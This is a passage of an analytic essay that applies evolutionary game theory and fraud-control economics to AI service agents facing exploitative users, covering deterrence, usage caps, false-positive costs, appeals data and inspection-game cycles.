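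When only providers have reputations, reputation pushes agents toward leniency, the opposite of what the drift argument predicts. But it doesn't discourage users from exploiting those agents. The condition r > c/b is most likely to hold for users on platforms that keep durable accounts and show a customer's record to every provider. It probably doesn't hold today for most users of separate shops and chatbots. Firms that want to change this will have to share customer records and have an accurate way to correct errors in them.

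## Models of unequal players, and what being exploited costs

In the donation game, a single number, c, is both what a user saves by cheating and what the agent loses by helping a cheat. For real agents, these amounts can differ widely. Someone who gets a shop's chatbot to do their homework may save $20 on a tutor, while the shop pays a few cents for computing. Someone who gets a refund by falsely claiming a laptop never arrived gains about as much as the shop loses. When the two sides' payoffs differ, a generous policy can last either because it deters exploiters or because the principal can afford the losses they cause.

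### Deterrence and affordability

Let g be what a user gains by exploiting the agent, v the value to the user of continued service, and ℓ the principal's loss. With v in place of b and g in place of c, the earlier deterrence condition becomes

δρ(1 − q)v ≥ g.

As before, δ is the chance that the user returns, ρ the chance that the agent recognises the user, and q the forgiveness rate. With δ = 0.8, ρ = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the left side is about half of v, so a user who could gain $20 stays honest if continued service is worth at least $40.

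The value of v depends on how much service the agent withholds. In the donation game, a permanent ban deterred no better than a single refusal, because a player who wanted forgiveness had to give up c while getting nothing back. But a shopper whom an agent turns away once loses only that purchase, so a longer refusal deters more, as long as the shopper can't open a new account.

The condition does not contain ℓ because users compare their own gain with their own risk. The size of a firm's losses from exploitation, even if they are ruinous, therefore does not affect how many people it deters.

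Whether the policy survives selection depends on its average earnings, and these do contain ℓ. If a share z of users exploit the agent and each of the others brings in m, the principal earns an average of

(1 − z)m − zℓ

per user. Suppose that an agent has 10,000 users a month, that 5% of them exploit it, and that each honest user brings in $1:

| Loss per exploiter | Total loss | Monthly earnings |
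|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | $10 | $9,490 |
| $19 | $9,500 | $0 |
| $40 | $20,000 | −$10,500 |

The break-even loss rises from $19 to $99 if exploiters make up 1% of users, and falls to $4 if they make up 20%. If each exploiter cost the agent two cents, they would have to make up 98% of users before the agent lost money.

Suppose that a check costs 10 cents per user and stops all exploitation without affecting honest users. The guarded policy then earns $8,500 whatever ℓ is, so the generous policy earns more only if ℓ is below $2. Between $2 and $19, the generous policy is still profitable, but a firm that compares the two will give it up. Real checks also turn away some honest users, which raises the $2 limit. This limit matters for the drift argument, which assumes that exploitation harms something the principal cares about. Below the limit, exploiters can be numerous and undeterred without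 giving the principal any reason to become stricter.

Barker and Bronstein (2016), in *Temporal Structure in Cooperative Interactions*, note that mechanisms to control exploitation between species are surprisingly rare, and propose that timing is part of the reason. When exploiters arrive after the partners have already exchanged benefits, they do little damage, so selection to keep them out is weak. By the same reasoning, a customer who pays full price and then wastes a support agent's time is a smaller problem than someone who takes a free trial and never pays.

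Tolerance, however, does not stop exploiters from growing in number, because a principal that only absorbs its losses leaves them as well off as before. *The roles of tolerance in the evolution, maintenance and breakdown of mutualism* contrasts tolerance with forms of partner choice that penalize cheats heavily.

### Automated repetition and caps on use

The two-cent figure assumes that each exploiter acts once a month. A person complaining to a support agent by hand may manage a few dozen requests, but a script can send one every second. At two cents each, those requests would cost the firm $1,728 a day. The script would use up the month's $9,490 in five and a half days and cost nearly $52,000 over 30 days. The relevant ℓ is therefore the loss per exploiter, or the loss per request times the number of requests that exploiter sends.

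A cap on use limits the second factor. If the firm allows each user 950 requests a month, no exploiter can cost it more than $19, and the firm at least breaks even when 5% of users are exploiters. A cap of 100 requests limits the cost to $2 per exploiter and $1,000 for all of them. The firm doesn't have to decide who is honest, and most honest users will never reach the limit. Those who do, such as a small business with many orders to track, are cut off because of other people's abuse unless the firm sells them a higher allowance.

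Caps apply to accounts, so they work only if it is hard to open many of them. But besides keeping the policy affordable, a cap can deter people from opening new accounts to exploit it. If each request is worth five cents to an exploiter, an account with no cap is worth $4,320 a day to someone whose script sends one request per second. An account capped at 100 requests is worth $5 in total, so even a small registration cost, such as buying another phone number, could make exploitation unprofitable.

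A firm might instead cap its total spending on free service. That protects the firm but not its other users, because one script can use up the budget before they arrive.

### Partner control when only one side can cheat

Biologists have studied unequal partners for decades, since different species rarely have the same options. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off larger "client" fish but also bites their healthy tissue. Most clients don't eat other fish, so they can't retaliate by eating the cleaner. But they can swim away, and they may also punish a cleaner that bites, go to a different one next time, or avoid one they have seen bite another client.

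*From parasitism to mutualism* (Johnstone and Bshary, 2002) models how the threat of leaving can restrain a cheat. As the victim gains more power to end the encounter, selection can favour less exploitation, and a parasitic relationship can become mutually beneficial. *Mutualism, market effects and partner control*, a later paper by Johnstone and Bshary, adds the time each side needs to find a new partner. In the later model, the cleaner chooses a level of exploitation x, and the client then chooses how long to stay, t. Cleaning gives each of them a benefit of 1 − e^(−t/k), which grows more slowly the longer the client stays. Exploitation reduces the client's payoff by xt and raises the cleaner's by a fixed multiple of that. The client leaves when staying brings in less than it could average elsewhere.

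A simplified calculation shows why replacement time matters. Let k = 1, let the cleaner gain exactly what the client loses, and fix the client's average elsewhere at 0.2 per unit of time. The client then stays for −ln(x + 0.2):

| Exploitation x | Client stays for | Cleaner's gain per 100 units of time, if a new client takes 1 unit to find | The same, if it takes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 | 31 | 3.7 |
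| 0.1 | 1.20 | 37 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 42 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 35 | 2.3 |

Of these levels, the cleaner does best at 0.3 when it can replace clients quickly and at 0.1 when it can't. If it gains only half of what the client loses and replacement is slow, it does best not to exploit at all.

In the full model, where both sides' search times depend on how common each is, exploitation falls as clients become scarcer relative to cleaners. Exploitation stops when clients are scarcer than cleaners and the temptation to cheat is small enough. When clients are abundant, cleaners may bite even if they gain nothing from biting, to get rid of a client whose parasites are running out. The model therefore needs two assumptions, that the victim can leave and that the exploiter can't immediately replace it. If cleaners can hinder clients from leaving, exploitation rises, and beyond some point the clients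 would be better off without the encounter.

An AI agent can end a conversation, but a user can usually start another in seconds. Its threat to leave is strong only if users can't easily get what it offers elsewhere, such as from a similar chatbot. A public service that must answer everyone, or an agent whose training makes it reluctant to end a conversation, is more like a client fish that can't swim away.

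### Partner choice and markets

In models of partner control, a player responds to the partner it has. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, argue that biologists relied on such models for too long and found few convincing cases of animals that cooperate purely because they meet repeatedly. Evidence has accumulated faster for partner choice, where individuals on one side compete to be chosen by the other. Leaving a cheat for a better partner also punishes the cheat, so Hammerstein and Noë regard partner choice as an extension of partner control. The Hawaiian bobtail squid, which houses bacteria that produce light for it, uses both. It admits only a few bacteria when it is young and somehow eliminates those that stay dark.

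Partner choice requires other partners to choose from and some way to tell good ones from bad. It can also help cheats, because, as the review *Game theory in biology* notes, a cheat who can switch freely may exploit one partner after another unless potential victims detect cheats better or switching lowers the cheat's payoff. Animals also don't always respond to supply and demand as market theory predicts. When few clients want cleaning, cleaner fish should be hungry and offer better service, but *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* reports that cleaner wrasse did not behave this way.

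In most AI services, users choose which agent to deal with. Honest users prefer a lenient agent, which gives firms a reason to offer one, but exploiters prefer it too. Suppose ten shops each have 9,500 honest users and 500 exploiters, and nine of the shops become strict. If all 5,000 exploiters move to the remaining lenient shop and the honest users stay where they are, the loss per exploiter at which that shop breaks even falls from $19 to $1.90. A firm may therefore be unable to afford leniency on its own, even if it could afford it when every other firm was lenient too. The lenient shop can offset this only if it also attracts enough honest customers.

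Firms can also choose users, for example by offering better terms to some than to others. But they may select for wealth more than for honesty. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* notes that people also pick partners for their resources and productivity, which can make inequality worse. An agent that is generous only to big spenders may avoid losses without rewarding cooperation.

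### When the slower side gains

A shop and its customers may both want a sale but disagree about who should pay for delivery. In evolutionary models of such conflicts, the side that adapts more slowly can end up with the better terms. Bergstrom and Lachmann named this result in *The Red King Effect* (2003), in contrast to the Red Queen effect, where each side has to keep evolving just to hold its place. They explain in a book chapter that a slowly evolving species can't easily change its behavior, which lets it commit to threats and bargain more effectively.

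Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, restate the model with two species, each of which can be generous or selfish. Both partners receive 2 if at least one is generous, and the generous ones share a cost of 1:

| | Partner generous | Partner selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous player earns** | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Selfish player earns** | 2 | 0 |

A species does better by being selfish if more than two thirds of the other species' members are generous, and by being generous otherwise. If both species start below two thirds, both become more generous, and the faster-evolving one passes two thirds first. From then on, the slower one does better by being selfish. If both start above two thirds, both become more selfish, and the faster one falls below two thirds first. The slower one then does better by being generous. The slower species gains overall because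 many more of the possible starting points have both species below two thirds than both above it. When one species evolved eight times more slowly than the other, most starting points led to the slower species' preferred outcome.

This reasoning also shows that the result is fragile. Gokhale and Traulsen found that when players interacted in groups of 20 instead of pairs, the threshold fell from 67% to about 6% and the faster side gained. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) found that unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners could also reverse the result. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) followed finite populations for much longer, until rare mutations had moved them back and forth between the two outcomes. In the game above, the slower side's advantage then disappeared or reversed,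 depending on what made that side slow.

Veller and colleagues found that faster evolution always helped when one side's gain was the other's loss. The Red King effect requires a relationship that both sides want to keep. Customers may learn to accept 10% off from a shop's agent that never offers more, because they still want the product. A fixed policy gives no such advantage against false refund claims, where the claimant wants only the money. The earlier result that a slowly changing host can extort its symbionts therefore supports fixed policies in bargaining, but not in fraud prevention.

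### Cooperation among unequals

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, asked when repeated encounters can sustain cooperation between players who differ in what they have and what they can do with it. In their main example, each of n players receives an endowment e every round and decides how much to put into a common pool. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity r, and all players share the total equally. Full cooperation can be an equilibrium if, for every player i with an endowment,

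(δ/n) × (sum of r × e over the other players) ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n)eᵢ.

The left side is what player i would lose next round if the others stopped contributing, and the right side is what i would gain now by keeping everything. v and g appear again, but they now differ between players, and cooperation fails if the condition fails for any one player.

In one example, two players have productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, and one has three times the other's endowment. If the richer player is more productive, full cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.23. If the richer player is less productive, it would need a δ above 1, which is impossible, because the richer player gains more by withholding than the poorer one can take away by withholding in return. Extreme inequality always prevents cooperation in this model, but moderate inequality can help if the more productive players have larger endowments.

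In an online experiment by Hauser and colleagues, contributions were much higher when the richer player was the more productive one than when the poorer player was, as the model predicted. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, found the same pattern in a study with more than 1,600 participants. In pairs, people contributed about 70% of their endowments when the richer player was more productive and 55% when the poorer player was. The benefit disappeared in games where the group earned nothing until its contributions reached a threshold. In those games, unequal endowments lowered total payoffs, probably because people disagreed about who should give how much. Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, found that the distribution that produces the most wealth is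 more unequal than the one that best protects cooperation when players are unlikely to meet again.

These models assume that everyone can see what the others contribute and can withhold something that matters to them. A shop's agent can withhold a lot from a business that depends on it, but very little from a passer-by, so a single policy will deter some users and not others. In the example where δρ(1 − q) is about one half and the possible gain is $20, users who value the service at more than $40 stay honest. Users who value it at less than $40 may exploit the agent, and the principal has to be able to afford the resulting losses.

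Unequal payoffs also mean that a fair share may not be an equal one. Suppose that an honest purchase is worth $5 to the customer and $1 to the shop. If the shop plays tit for tat, over a long relationship it cooperates as often as the customer does, so the gains stay at five to one. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) treats this kind of proportional sharing as fair and distinguishes it from equal sharing. An agent can therefore accept much less than half of the gains without being exploited.

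### What an agent can withhold, and what a user can find out

AI agents and their users are unequal in power, in how freely they can experiment and in what they know. An agent can refuse service but can rarely punish, so the most it can take from a user is v. A more capable agent is worth more to honest users, which raises v, but it may also be worth more to exploiters, which raises g. Greater capability strengthens deterrence only if it raises v by a larger proportion than g.

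Users can also test a fixed policy repeatedly. If a false story works 1% of the time, the probability of at least one success is 18% in 20 independent attempts and 95% in 300. Users lose almost nothing when they are refused, so they have little reason to stop. If success is worth $40, each attempt is worth 40 cents on average, and a firm can discourage attempts by making users lose more than that in time, money or standing each time they try. Limiting the number of claims has a similar effect, but both measures again require the agent to recognise the user.

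An agent may know the returns policy, the product and consumer law far better than the customer, but the customer knows whether the parcel arrived and whether this is their third account. The agent's general knowledge makes its service more valuable but does not raise ρ. Delivery records and purchase histories would do more to deter exploitation than a more knowledgeable model would.

Agents can therefore most plausibly deter exploiters when their users depend on a lasting account. They can most plausibly withstand exploitation when they give away only answers and computing time and the firm caps use. Agents that can hand over money, goods or confidential information often can do neither without some checks.

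The analysis so far counts only the principal's losses. Suppose that the 500 exploiters use an agent to write fraudulent messages, and that each of them cheats somebody out of $1,000. The firm still loses two cents per exploiter, or $10, while the victims lose $500,000. If the firm considers only its own losses, it has no reason to change the policy. In a milder example, a self-driving car that lets everyone in may do its operator little harm, but it also delays the drivers queuing behind it.

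Liability can move some of this cost back to the principal. In the fraud example, the agent would stop being profitable if the firm had to pay about 1.9% of the victims' losses. Without liability, those losses affect neither the firm's earnings nor the user's choice between g and v, so a policy that is generous to fraudsters can survive even though it does far more harm than good.

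## Mistaking honest users for exploiters

Firms can limit their losses with a guarded policy, but any check that stops exploiters also stops some honest users. An honest customer may lose a refund or an account because an agent has mistaken them for a fraudster. This mistake is harder to correct than misperceiving a single act. An agent that wrongly believes a customer kept an item they had returned may still sell to them next week, and later orders give it new evidence. But if it has classified the customer as a fraudster, it will interpret later claims in that light. If it refuses all further business, the customer can't prove it wrong, and a policy of forgiving a third of suspicious acts won't help them.

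### When a guarded policy pays

Suppose that a share x of an agent's users are exploiters. A guard, such as a fraud check, catches each exploiter with probability s and saves the principal L each time. With probability f it treats an honest user as an exploiter (a false positive), and each wrongful refusal costs H. Per user, the guard saves xsL on average and costs (1 − x)fH, so it pays only if

x/(1 − x) > fH/(sL).

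Let s = 0.9, f = 0.05, L = $20 and H = $60. Then fH is $3 and sL is $18, so there must be more than one exploiter for every six honest users, or about 14% of all users. For 10,000 users, the guard has these effects:

| Share of exploiters | Exploiters caught | Honest users refused | Honest share of those refused | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% | −$27,900 |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% | −$19,500 |
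| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% | +$12,000 |

If exploiters make up 5% of users, there are 19 honest users for each exploiter. A guard that wrongly flags only one honest user in twenty will then flag about as many honest users as exploiters, even if it catches every exploiter. Statisticians call the share of exploiters the base rate, which is easy to overlook when judging a single suspicious claim.

A firm can also change how much evidence the agent needs before it refuses someone. Refusing a user saves money only if the probability that they are an exploiter is above H/(H + L), which is 75% here. When 5% of users are exploiters, a flagged user has only a 49% chance of being one. If requiring stronger evidence lowers s to 0.5 and f to 0.005, the agent catches 250 exploiters, saving $5,000, and refuses about 48 honest users, costing $2,850. The firm does better with this guard even though more exploiters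 get through, and the guard saves money whenever exploiters make up more than 2.9% of users.

The formula leaves out the resources the check uses and any effect on how many people try to exploit the agent. It therefore undervalues a guard that deters exploiters.

### What counts as harm

The result depends heavily on what the firm includes in H:

| What H includes | H | Guarding pays above |
|---|---|---|
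| Lost profit on one sale | $10 | 2.7% exploiters |
| Also $50 of lost future profit | $60 | 14.3% |
| Also $40 of harm to the user | $100 | 21.7% |

If 5% of users are exploiters, a firm that counts only the lost sale will calculate that it gains $4,250 per 10,000 users from the guard. If it also counts lost future business, it will calculate a loss of $19,500. Harm to the user, including wasted time, missing money and the distress of being accused, doesn't affect the firm's earnings unless the law or the firm's values make it count.

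Larger losses to exploiters have the opposite effect. If each exploiter would get a $2,000 laptop without a guard, a guard with the original error rates saves more than it costs once exploiters exceed 0.17% of users, even with H at $60. The cost of wrongful refusals therefore favors unguarded generosity mainly where agents give away small amounts.

### Mistaking a lasting relationship for a one-off meeting

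When one kind of error does more harm than another, the best decision rule makes the less harmful error more often, even if that means more errors overall. Psychologists call this error management. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) uses it to explain why people are often generous to strangers they don't expect to meet again.

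Each simulation followed a population of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. In each generation, random pairs played a donation game with c = 1, some only once and others repeatedly. The agents didn't know which kind of meeting they were in. Each saw only a number that tended to be higher in repeated meetings, then chose either to play tit for tat or to defect throughout. Across 3,000 runs, the simulations varied b from 1.5 to 10, the average length of repeated meetings from 2 to 100 rounds, the share of one-off meetings from 10% to 90%, and how clearly the number distinguished the two kinds of meeting.

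The agents worked out as accurately as possible which kind of meeting was more likely. What evolved was their probability of cooperating when they believed that a meeting was one-off, which started near zero. With b = 3 and half of all meetings one-off, it changed as follows:

| Chance that a "one-off" belief is wrong | Average length of repeated meetings | Cooperation despite the belief |
|---|---|---|
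| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

This happens because mistaking a lasting relationship for a one-off loses more than the opposite mistake. Over five rounds, cooperating with a tit for tat player earns 10 and defecting earns 3, so the first mistake loses 7, while the second loses 1. If the partner is willing to cooperate, cooperating therefore earns more on average when the chance of a lasting relationship is above 12.5%. With ten rounds, the threshold is 5.6%. The 7% chance in the last row is only slightly higher, which probably explains why cooperation evolved less strongly there.

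In another 3,000 runs, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the evidence they needed to form a belief could evolve. In the example with b = 3, they evolved to cooperate in about 60% of one-off meetings and to defect in only 1% of repeated ones. The general pattern also held when 5% of intended cooperation failed and agents responded to a single defection by never cooperating again. Krasnow and Delton (2016) point out in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* that generosity in one-off meetings failed to evolve mostly where cooperation wasn't advantageous in repeated meetings either.

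### Objections to the simulations

The biologists McNally and Tanner objected that defectors in the model never switch to cooperating. A hesitant player who defects first and cooperates later would lose less by misjudging a relationship. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) accepted that this would weaken selection for generosity but argued, without offering new simulations, that selection would still favor generosity.

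Matthew Zefferman ran four sets of simulations in 2014. Two reproduced the original result, but generosity in one-off meetings did not evolve in the other two, which had a different mix of strategies. In *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, Delton and Krasnow (2014) reply that in this mix, defecting is the best opening move even in a relationship that is certain to last, so an agent loses nothing by mistaking such a relationship for a one-off. This seems a fair defence, but it means that the result holds only where a bad start does lasting damage.

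In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues doubt that repeated meetings alone can sustain cooperation. Players in their simulations choose how much to give, and some strategies respond to small gifts with larger ones and to large gifts with smaller ones. With these strategies allowed, cooperation often spread but never lasted, and raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. Cooperation became much more robust when groups also competed. If Efferson and colleagues are right, the original simulations assume relationships that evolution could not have maintained by repetition alone. This matters more for the origins of human generosity than for a shop, which can see from its accounts how much returning customers are worth.

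For AI agents, a more important assumption in the simulations is that the evidence about a meeting doesn't depend on the partner's strategy, so exploiters can't fake it. But a real exploiter can make several small purchases to look like a loyal customer before claiming a large refund. Wrongly rejecting a newcomer still does more harm than wrongly trusting one, which favours giving newcomers a chance, but an agent should trust signs of loyalty less if they are easy to imitate.

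### Graded responses and permanent bans

Permanently banning an honest user by mistake loses all of that user's future business. A graded response starts with something milder, such as asking again, and becomes stricter only if the evidence against the user gets stronger. This lowers H because most honest users can clear themselves before they lose much.

Suppose that the agent in the first example asks flagged users for a photograph instead of refusing them. The request costs $3 in annoyance for each flagged honest user, and 10% of them can't provide one and leave. H falls from $60 to 3 + 0.1 × 60 = $9. If 30% of flagged exploiters produce a convincing fake, the average saving per flagged exploiter falls from $20 to $14. Guarding is now worthwhile when exploiters make up more than 3.4% of users, down from 14%. If they make up 5%, the firm gains about $2,000 per 10,000 users, whereas refusing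 everyone flagged would lose $19,500.

Another mild response is a low refund limit for new customers, which caps the loss while the agent learns more about them. Delaying a refund gives the courier time to confirm that a returned parcel has arrived, though it hurts customers who need the money quickly. A second chance gives every exploiter one success but reduces wrongful refusals. If the agent refuses only users it has flagged twice, and its errors are independent, the false-positive rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, while detection falls only from 90% to 81%. But an AI agent often repeats its misreadings, so wrongful refusals would probably fall by less.

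Bans still make sense where one more offence could do great damage, or where the evidence is very strong. Otherwise, a firm can reserve them for users who have failed the milder steps.

### A guarded policy that suspended first

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a guarded policy that skipped the milder steps. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to families living in the UK. To find claimants who had moved abroad, it had the Home Office match its records against airline data. Staff handled the cases, but the same arithmetic applies to AI agents.

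In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and HMRC investigated 4,183 whom the matching flagged. HMRC found 54% of them ineligible and cleared the other 46%. Staff cleared 527 of the eligible claimants by checking employment records before HMRC contacted anyone. If nearly everyone else in the sample was eligible, the matching wrongly flagged only about 1% of eligible claimants, yet almost half of the people it flagged were eligible.

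When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped this early check because its temporary staff lacked the experience to do it. By October it had opened 23,794 cases, suspending payments immediately and then asking for evidence. Many claimants received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. By April 2026, HMRC had cleared 59% of the claimants and found 38% ineligible, though it had relaxed its evidence requirements, which may have raised the share it cleared. Some claimants had booked flights they never took, and others had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned by land through Ireland.

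The expansion may still have saved more than it cost. HMRC estimates gross savings of £60 million, so each wrongful suspension would have had to cost about £4,200 to cancel out those savings. When L is large, a guard can be profitable even if a high share of the people it flags are honest. But HMRC could probably have made most of these savings with much less harm. Since March 2026, it has checked employment records first and given claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends payments.

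### What appeals can and can't correct

An appeal makes a refusal reversible only for people who use it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for bans from the company's AI services, for reasons that include breaches of its usage policy and use from unsupported regions. Together with Anthropic's figures for the previous half-year, they show how few banned users appeal:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
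|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 (3.6% of bans) | 398,000 (3.5%) |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 (3.3% of appeals) | 42,000 (10.6%) |

None of these percentages is a false-positive rate, which would require knowing how many honest users there were and how many of them Anthropic banned. They also don't measure the share of bans that were mistaken. For the first half of 2026, 10.6% is probably too high an estimate of that share, because honest users are probably more likely to appeal than other banned users. The 42,000 overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans, which is probably too low an estimate because some honest users never appeal.

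Reversals are more common on online platforms in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals in two years. That is about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested (Pingen, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). These decisions include post removals and reduced visibility as well as account suspensions.

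If only 3.5% of the 475 wrongly refused customers in the earlier example appealed, even a perfect appeals process would help about 17 of them. A check the firm runs itself can help people who would never have appealed. HMRC restored 5,327 payments automatically after it reintroduced a simplified employment check. Firms can also limit the harm of a ban that stays in place. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that individual users banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data.

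### Costs that an operator does not see

A firm has records of the refunds and goods it loses to exploiters, but honest users whom its agent refuses often leave without complaining. The firm may even count those refusals as savings. If every user flagged in the earlier example had claimed a $20 refund, the firm would save $9,000 by refusing 450 exploiters and withhold $9,500 it owed to 475 honest customers. A report on the guard would show $18,500 in savings. The lost business would later reduce sales slightly, but the firm might not connect the drop with its refund checks. It also won't hear from people who saw a long form and never made a claim, or from friends whom a refused customer warned away.

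A low number of complaints therefore doesn't show that a guard does little harm. HMRC told the National Audit Office that complaints and compensation had remained low. It had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, or about 23 pence for each claimant it eventually cleared. That figure leaves out claimants' time and distress, the more than 22,500 phone calls, and the damage to public trust. HMRC couldn't say how long it took on average to restore a payment.

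An AI agent that learns from its results has the same blind spot. If it pays a false claim, the firm may later discover that the parcel arrived. If it refuses a true claim and the customer leaves, its data won't show that the refusal was a mistake. Training on such data is likely to make the agent stricter than the principal's interests justify. This supports the drift argument, although better measurement could correct the bias. For example, the firm could approve 100 randomly chosen flagged claims and investigate them afterwards. If each claim is for $20 and 5% of users are exploiters, this would cost about $970 in false claims. The firm could then estimate the share of flagged users who are honest to within about ten percentage points, provided that its investigators can tell true claims from false ones.

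AI agents are well suited to graded responses because they can ask a question or check a delivery record with little effort. A shop probably has good reason to stay generous if its customers return often and claim small amounts, because it loses business when it refuses honest ones. That loss gives much less reason for generosity to a service that hands valuable things to anonymous strangers, since an honest stranger it refuses would have brought in little anyway.

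## Models of exploitation that spreads among users

In the models so far, the share of exploiters is fixed, but real users copy what works and give up what stops working. A fraud check that pays for itself when 20% of users are exploiters may not do so a year later, because some of them will have given up. If the firm then drops the check, others may start. Game theorists study this mutual adjustment between offenders and the people who police them as the inspection game.

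### Users and agents as two populations

Let x be the share of users who exploit an agent, and y the share of encounters in which the agent is guarded. An exploiter who succeeds gains g. In a guarded encounter, the agent catches an exploiter with probability s, and the exploiter then gains nothing and forfeits F, such as the value of a closed account. Exploiting therefore brings in (1 − sy)g − syF more than honesty on average. If users copy those who do better, the replicator dynamics gives

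rate of change of x = x(1 − x)[g − sy(g + F)].

Exploitation spreads while the bracket is positive, and more slowly as agents become more guarded. Users are indifferent when

y = g/(s(g + F)).

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) analyses a general inspection game that also allows for imperfect detection. The formula here ignores harm to honest users. If guarded agents sometimes refuse honest users too, users gain less from being honest, so deterring exploitation takes slightly more guarding.

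Firms adjust as well. With the fraud check from the example of mistaken refusals (s = 0.9, a 5% false-positive rate, $20 saved per exploiter caught and $60 lost per honest user refused), guarding pays only when more than 14% of users are exploiters. Suppose that an exploiter gains the same $20 that the shop loses. Neither side then has a reason to change at these levels:

| Forfeit F | Guarded encounters | Exploiters | Honest users refused, per 10,000 users |
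|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 56% | 14% | 238 |
| $40 | 37% | 14% | 159 |
| $80 | 22% | 14% | 95 |

A heavier forfeit reduces guarding but doesn't change the rate of exploitation. If it deterred enough users to bring exploiters below 14%, firms would save money by removing guards, and they would keep removing them until exploitation became profitable again. Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. In the example, honest users benefit from the heavier forfeit because fewer of them meet a guarded agent, but the firm loses $2.86 per user in every row.

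A heavier forfeit could even increase exploitation. If wrongly flagged honest users also lose their accounts, and this raises the cost of a wrongful refusal from $60 to $100, guarding is worthwhile only when exploiters make up more than 22% of users, so their share settles at 22%. A more accurate guard does reduce exploitation. The stricter standard of evidence described earlier wrongly refuses far fewer honest users, and under it the share of exploiters falls to 2.9%.

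If exploiters forfeit nothing, the formula gives a y of 1.11, which is impossible. Exploiting is then worthwhile even if every agent is guarded, because one attempt in ten succeeds and exploiters lose nothing on the other nine. In *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025), most randomly generated games settled in a state like this, where attackers always attack and defenders always defend. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) suggests penalising failed attempts too.

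Laboratory evidence only partly supports the result about penalties. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play 30 rounds. Half could steal from one another, gaining 5 points per theft. The other half could pay to inspect a possible thief and earned a reward for catching one. In theory, raising the fine from 6 points to 25 should have cut inspection from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. In sessions where the fine rose halfway through, inspection fell only from roughly 50% to 35%, and theft also fell, from roughly 60% to 40%. Simulated players whose decisions were about half random behaved similarly. A heavier forfeit would therefore probably deter some exploiters of AI agents, but less than a firm might expect if it ignored its own temptation to inspect less.

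### Why both shares can cycle

The two populations would stay at the levels in the table if they started there, but they don't move toward those levels from elsewhere. Suppose F is $40 and 37% of encounters are guarded, but only 5% of users are exploiters. Guarding now costs more than it saves, so firms guard less. Exploiting then pays, and more users copy it. Once exploiters pass 14%, guarding becomes worthwhile again and starts to rise, but exploitation keeps growing until guarding is back above 37%. By then, 29% of users are exploiters. Their share then falls back to 5%, and the cycle repeats. If both sides respond equally strongly to a given gain, guarding swings between 27% and 48%.

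These cycles don't require a gradual shift to unconditional cooperation, as cycles within a single population do. Andreozzi (2002), in *Oscilliations in the Enforcement of Law*, showed that in two large populations, the rate of offending averages out over time to its equilibrium value, which is 14% here. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, found the same in a model where players imitate others on their own side. Heavier penalties did not change the average rate, but they could raise its peaks.

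It isn't clear how often real populations behave this way. In Rauhut and Junker's simulations, the oscillations quickly faded when players made somewhat random decisions. *Fraud Cycles*, by Gong, Williams and McAfee, predicts cycles from an evolutionary theory and finds that recorded frauds rise and fall in a markedly different pattern from other offences. There is little public evidence either way for AI services.

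A firm can also avoid the cycle by committing to check a random 40% of claims. If users know this, exploiting loses money on average and should die out. Refusing some honest users still costs the firm $1.20 per user, but that is less than half of the $2.86 it loses at the balance point. Penalties now help the firm too, because at F = $80 it needs to check only about 25% of claims. As with any promise of random checks, the firm will be tempted to check less, especially once almost no users are exploiting it.

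### One weakness in every copy

Finding a new way to exploit an agent takes effort, which is more worthwhile if many agents share the weakness. Suppose that a technique takes $100 worth of work to discover and brings in $20 from each shop whose agent has the weakness. The search isn't worthwhile if the technique works at only one shop, but at ten shops it brings in $200. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built on it, and that separately developed models may share weaknesses too. According to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), smaller models can also inherit exploitable defects from the larger models used to train them. Switching to another supplier may therefore protect a shop less than its owner expects.

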